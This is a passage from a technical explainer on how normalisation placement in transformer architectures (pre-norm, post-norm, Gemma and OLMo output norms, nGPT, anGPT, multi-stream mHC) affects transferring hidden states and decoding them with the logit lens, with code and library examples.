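W_in contains the embeddings, W_out contains the unembedding rows, and W_out⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_out, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square. W_a is the matrix that best converts each token's unembedding row into its embedding. Suppose token A has the unembedding row (2, 0) and the embedding (0, 3), while token B has the unembedding row (0, 1) and the embedding (1, 0). W_a then converts the state (2, 0) into A's embedding, and it converts (1, 0.5), the average of the two unembedding rows, into (0.5, 1.5),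 the average of the two embeddings.

In this case, the normalised state is the correct one to use. The unembedding rows apply to vectors that the gain has already scaled, so converting a raw state would give each coordinate the wrong weight.

However, the formula does not set the embedding's length. Doubling the state's length doubles the embedding's length, and a normalised state can be many times longer than an unembedding row. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, W_a is also approximately the identity matrix, so it leaves the state almost unchanged. An implementation may therefore need to rescale the embedding separately.

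Zou and colleagues report that applying W_a improved accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percent on three benchmarks, and in their plots the converted states lie close to ordinary embeddings. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy peaked at about 40 to 80 fed-back states and then levelled off or fell. Zou and colleagues suggest that further states add redundant information. Because each state becomes the input for the next, a gradual drift in length or direction could also stop accuracy from improving. Recording the length and direction of the state at every step would test this.

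The agents in LatentMAS are language models with different roles, and they pass one another the keys and values from every layer rather than hidden states. Attention reads these vectors from earlier tokens, and later tokens have no other access to earlier ones. The model computes the keys and values from normalised copies of the stream. If two agents are copies of the same model, the receiving agent gets exactly what it would have computed itself, so nothing needs rescaling.

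### A norm applied in the wrong place

Mismatched states can also reach ordinary users through software that runs models. For example, Hugging Face's text-generation-inference server wrongly applied the SigLIP encoder's last LayerNorm to image vectors meant for LLaVA-Next. Commit 30be1884 (change 2459) fixed the bug. According to *Fix*, the server's code for CLIP, another image encoder, already left the norm out.

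The same commit also changed the code for PaliGemma, which also uses SigLIP, to account for the norm. Whether to apply a norm thus depends on the receiving model, and a shared encoder has to support both choices. The serving library vLLM makes this choice an explicit setting. Its code for two related models, *llava next* and *llava onevision*, builds the encoder with `require_post_norm=False`.

Other interfaces make it easier to get the wrong vector. In vLLM's *lfm2 siglip2*, users can list the encoder layers whose states they want, but if they list none, they get the last layer's output after the norm. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives LLaVA-Next's default as the second-to-last layer (−2), so code that takes the encoder's final output instead would get a vector that has passed through one more block and a norm.

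The commit doesn't report how much the extra norm harmed answers. The model would still have produced text without an error message, because the vectors had the right number of coordinates. But the projector was trained on vectors without the norm, and its weights are fixed after training.

### Checking a transfer

To transfer a state, you need to record exactly where it was read and where it will be inserted: the model, the block, the token position, and whether the vector comes before or after a norm. Some differences between the two points are harmless. For example, TransformerLens removes the mean from GPT-2's raw states, but inserting such a state into the ordinary version of GPT-2 is safe because every LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. A difference in gain or a block index that is off by one is unsafe.

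The next step is to compare the inserted vectors with ordinary states at the destination. Useful measures are the length, the distance from the layer's average, and the cosine with that average, all computed without the first few tokens. Comparing the lengths alone would have revealed a problem with the normalised states in BAGEL and SenseNova-U1. But passing this comparison isn't enough. The length-corrected states still failed, even though they were at the right distance from the average as far as the formula could ensure it.

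If the source and destination are the same layer of the same model, an exact test is available. After block k, the model's output depends only on the states of all the tokens at that point. A researcher can therefore run a second prompt with the same number of tokens, replace all its states after block k with those from the first prompt, and expect the first prompt's logits. For a Llama or Qwen2 model and unpadded prompts, the code is:

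```python
k = 18
with torch.no_grad():
    first = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True, use_cache=False)
state = first.hidden_states[k]

def insert(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (state,) + output[1:]
    return state

handle = model.model.layers[k - 1].register_forward_hook(insert)
with torch.no_grad():
    second = model(**other_inputs, use_cache=False)
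handle.remove()

print((second.logits - first.logits).abs().max())
```

The difference should be zero or close to rounding error. The two prompts need to differ, because otherwise the test would pass even if the insertion never happened. Setting k to the number of blocks should make the test fail, since the last entry of `hidden_states` is already normalised and the model would normalise it again. Unlike the logit-reconstruction test, this test also detects a wrong length at earlier layers, because later blocks add to the inserted state.

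A transfer to another layer or model has no exact output to reproduce, so it has to be tested on examples with a known answer. Braun and colleagues' 12 common words are such examples. If inserting the state of "elephant" from a plain sentence doesn't produce text about an elephant, a failure on a harder question isn't evidence about what the model represents. Running the same request without an inserted state shows how often the right answer would appear anyway.

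## What changes in models that place their norms differently?

A pre-norm model adds every sublayer's output to an unnormalised stream, then applies one final norm. Other designs normalise the stream itself, normalise each sublayer's output, hold the stream at a fixed length, or split it into several streams. These changes affect whether the state between blocks is still a plain sum and which steps turn it into logits.

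### Post-norm models

The original transformer and BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, are post-norm models. Each block computes

```
h'  = Norm(h  + Attention(h))
h'' = Norm(h' + MLP(h'))
```

In post-norm models, the state between blocks is the output of a norm, including its gain and bias, so the sublayers read it directly. The unnormalised sum exists only as the norm's input. The last block also ends with a norm, so there is no separate final norm and no ambiguity about whether a library returns the state before or after it. BERT's word-prediction head contains a LayerNorm, but it comes after another weight matrix and an activation function, so it is part of the head.

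Vigneaux and colleagues also probed BERT-base, which has 12 blocks that each change the stream twice, once per sublayer. They read the stream at 26 points, two before the first block and one after each of the 24 sublayers. Counting from 0, the states after whole blocks are at the odd-numbered points from 3 to 25.

Every norm rescales everything that earlier sublayers wrote. If each output is perpendicular to the state and half as long, and all gains are 1, each norm leaves the older content at 89 percent of its previous size. After 24 sublayers, the embedding is down to 7 percent. In a pre-norm model with the same proportions, the final norm would shrink the embedding just as much, but in a single step. Attribution in a post-norm model needs the gain and divisor of every later norm. For a vector c that enters the stream just before norm k, with K norms in total, its share of the final state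 is

```
share of c = (g_k ⊙ … ⊙ g_K ⊙ c) / (s_k · … · s_K)
```

LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean of c at each step and keeping each norm's bias as a separate term. The shares add up exactly, but the weights vary by token and coordinate.

### A logit lens for a chess network

The standard logit lens applies the final norm and the unembedding to an earlier state. In a pre-norm model, this is equivalent to setting every later sublayer's output to zero. The equivalence fails in a post-norm model because the state would still pass through all the later norms, and their gains change its direction.

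Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, solved this for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is a post-norm transformer with 15 blocks. They set the later sublayers' outputs to zero but keep the norms that follow them:

```
lens(h) = Head( N_K( … N_{k+1}(h) … ) )
N(x)_i  = g_i · (x_i − μ) / σ
```

Here norm k is the last norm the state has passed through, and the head turns the state into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues also drop the later norms' biases. Each of these biases, like a sublayer's output, is a vector the model adds after the point being read.

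Running a norm twice is an error in a pre-norm model, but here the model itself applies each repeated norm, so leaving one out would give some coordinates the wrong weight. Leela's design, DeepNorm, also multiplies the stream by a constant before each addition. The norm cancels that constant when the sublayer's output is zero.

To check that the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues played the move preferences from each depth against one another. The rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after six blocks, 1,082 after 11, 1,670 after 14, and 2,268 for the full network. But the move rankings barely correlated with the final ranking until the last few blocks. Either the network's preferences really do change late, or the middle states use directions that the head can't decode properly. Keeping the norms doesn't fix the second problem, which also affects the ordinary logit lens.

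Sandmann and colleagues used the lens to find chess puzzles that the network solved at an intermediate layer but got wrong in its output. In 63.4 percent of these, the right move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer, which points to the last MLP as the main cause. Later layers seemed to favour safer moves, so they steered the network against that tendency and recovered 71.7 percent of the puzzles. They judged success by the network's output, so this support for their explanation doesn't depend entirely on the lens.

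### Norms on each sublayer's output

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output:

```
Gemma 2 and 3:  h' = h + Norm_out(Attention(Norm_in(h)))
OLMo 2:         h' = h + Norm_out(Attention(h))
```

The MLP follows the same pattern. In all three models, the stream is still a plain sum, and a separate final norm follows the last block. The standard logit lens still works because RMSNorm without a bias maps zero to zero, so the extra norms add nothing when one sets the outputs of later sublayers to zero. Gemma 2 then uses a smooth function to keep each logit between −30 and 30. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but calculating the model's probabilities requires it.

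The output norm changes the size of each term added to the stream. It discards the length of what a sublayer computes, so the sublayer can write a longer vector for one token than for another only if the vector's direction has larger gains. This may be why the stream in Gemma-2-2B grows at the rate expected for contributions of equal length, although GPT-2 small comes close to that rate without output norms.

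The output norm also complicates attribution in two ways. First, a hook on the attention module copies the vector before the output norm, but the model adds the normalized vector to the stream. In Hugging Face's code, that normalized vector is the output of `post_attention_layernorm`, but in Llama the module of that name is the norm before the MLP. Second, the attention heads' outputs are summed before the output norm, so splitting a logit by head requires freezing that norm's divisor as well as the final norm's.

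The length of the stream matters more in OLMo 2 than in an ordinary pre-norm model. Its MLP reads the unnormalised stream and contains a nonlinear activation function, so doubling the stream's length can change the direction of the MLP's output. If a researcher inserts a state of the wrong length, the error therefore affects the next MLP, whereas in a pre-norm model it appears only when the model adds to the state.

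### Streams of a fixed length

nGPT, the normalised transformer, keeps every state at length 1. Franke and colleagues designed an approximate version, anGPT, that avoids computing most of these lengths. Both replace the addition with a step from the old state h towards u, the sublayer's output scaled to length 1:

```
nGPT:   h_new = (h + α(u − h)) / |h + α(u − h)|
anGPT:  h_new = (h + α(u − h)) · ν,   where  ν = 1 / √(1 − 2α + 2α²)
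```

The models learn a separate α for each coordinate, but this example uses a single value for simplicity. With α at 0.1, ν is about 1.104. If u is perpendicular to h, the new state in anGPT has length exactly 1. If u points the same way as h, the length is 1.10, and if it points the opposite way, the length is 0.88. Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a constant can approximate the true divisor.

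The state in either model is a weighted combination of everything written so far, with older contributions shrinking at each step. In nGPT, the weights depend on the token because the divisor does, but in anGPT, α and ν are the same for every token after training. anGPT's logits are therefore an exactly linear function of the scaled sublayer outputs, so direct logit attribution between sublayers needs no frozen divisor, as in the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. Splitting u itself by attention head still requires a frozen divisor.

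Neither model has a final norm. They compute the logits as

```
logits = s_z · (W_U · h)
```

where s_z is a scale for the logits. To decode an earlier state, one applies this formula to it directly. Setting later outputs u to zero is a poor substitute for skipping those updates, because the model would then multiply each coordinate by its own value of 1 − α and change the state's direction. A researcher also shouldn't rescale anGPT's states to length 1 first. The model doesn't do so, and a final state that is 5 percent longer has logits 5 percent larger.

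### Several parallel streams

Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, give each token n residual streams instead of one. The state becomes a matrix X with one row per stream. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update for a sublayer F as

```
X_new = H_res · X + H_postᵀ · F(H_pre · X)
```

H_pre combines the streams into one input vector for the sublayer, H_post sets how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. The model computes these weights partly from the token's current state, so they differ between tokens.

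With mixing, a stream is no longer a plain sum of what sublayers wrote to it. Xie and colleagues found that mixing accounts for most of the reduction in loss (0.022 of 0.027). But in a 27-billion-parameter model, the accumulated mixing matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped around training step 12,000. Their manifold-constrained version, mHC, requires H_res to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1.

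This constraint is useful for interpretability because the columns add up to 1, so mixing moves content between streams without changing the streams' total. In this invented example with two streams, the mixing matrix has 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. The sublayer outputs (1, 1), which the first stream receives with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 0.5.

| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Sum of streams |
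|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |
| After mixing | (3, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | (4, 2) |
| After adding the output | (4, 1.5) | (1.5, 2) | (5.5, 3.5) |

The sum of the streams is still an accumulated total, in which each sublayer's output counts with its combined weight, 1.5 in the example. However, the model can weight the streams unequally at the end. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (3.75, 1.55), where coordinate 1 is larger, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give (1.75, 1.95), where coordinate 2 is larger. A researcher who averages the streams can therefore get the wrong top token.

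According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash all use mHC with four streams. Each stream holds 7,168 numbers in V4-Pro and 4,096 in V4-Flash. The V4 models copy the embedding into all four streams before the first block. After the last block, a learned module combines the streams into one vector, which passes through a final RMSNorm and the unembedding. In vLLM's code, this module computes one weight per stream from the normalised streams and adds up the weighted streams. V4.1-Flash takes the weights from its last sublayer instead.

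Other recent models have similar designs. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified mHC with four streams. HY V4, which vLLM supports, also merges its streams with computed weights before the final norm.

The logit lens sets the outputs of later sublayers to zero, but this leaves the mixing between streams in place. The closest equivalent to the logit lens is therefore to let the streams mix through the remaining layers, combine them with the model's own module, and apply the final norm and unembedding. Combining the streams straight after block l is simpler but can give a different result. In the example, each mixing step halves the difference between the two streams, so after ten steps they would be nearly identical and the weights used to combine them would hardly affect the direction.

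*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts activation patching and ablation to models with several streams. Replacing a token's complete state means replacing all its streams, since later layers would otherwise mix the new stream with the old ones. Averaging the streams could hide real differences between them, especially in models like those in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which trains different streams for different objectives.

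### What libraries return for DeepSeek V4

Hugging Face's documentation for *DeepSeek-V4*, in version 5.8.1 of transformers, describes the state within the blocks as an array with four axes (text, token, stream and coordinate). But its entry for `hidden_states` lists only the standard three, without the stream axis. The commit that added the model, transformers' *Add DeepSeek V4*, replaces the library's usual test of hidden states, so the `hidden_states` entries between blocks probably keep all four streams. Printing the shape of every entry would show whether they do.

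vLLM's main model returns the normalised final state, since the code in vLLM's *deepseek v4* applies the unembedding to it without another norm. The same code saves the uncombined streams separately for a draft model, as one row of 16,384 numbers per token for V4-Flash, which a researcher can split into four vectors of 4,096. One of the draft models, DSpark, follows the opposite convention: it returns its combined vector before the norm and applies the norm when computing logits.

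In NVIDIA's NeMo code for DeepSeek V4, `hidden_states` is a single array, not a tuple with one entry per layer. It holds only the final vectors that enter the unembedding, so it doesn't include the separate streams or any earlier state.

### How to decode each design

| Design | State after block l | Is it a plain sum? | Separate final norm? | How to decode it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (GPT-2, Llama 3) | Everything written so far | Yes | Yes | Final norm once, then unembedding |
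| Post-norm (original transformer, BERT, Leela) | Output of a norm, including gain and bias | No, each norm rescales earlier content | No | All later norms in order, without their biases, then the model's output head |
| Output norms (Gemma 2 and 3, OLMo 2) | Embedding plus normalised sublayer outputs | Yes | Yes | Final norm once, then unembedding; include Gemma 2's limit on logits |
| nGPT | Weighted combination, rescaled to length 1 | No | No | Unembedding and logit scale, without a norm |
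| anGPT | Weighted combination, with length close to 1 | No, but the weights are the same for every token | No | Unembedding and logit scale, without rescaling the state |
| mHC (DeepSeek V4) | Several vectors per token | Only the sum of the streams, with weighted outputs | Yes, after combining the streams | Remaining mixing steps, the model's own combination, final norm once, then unembedding |
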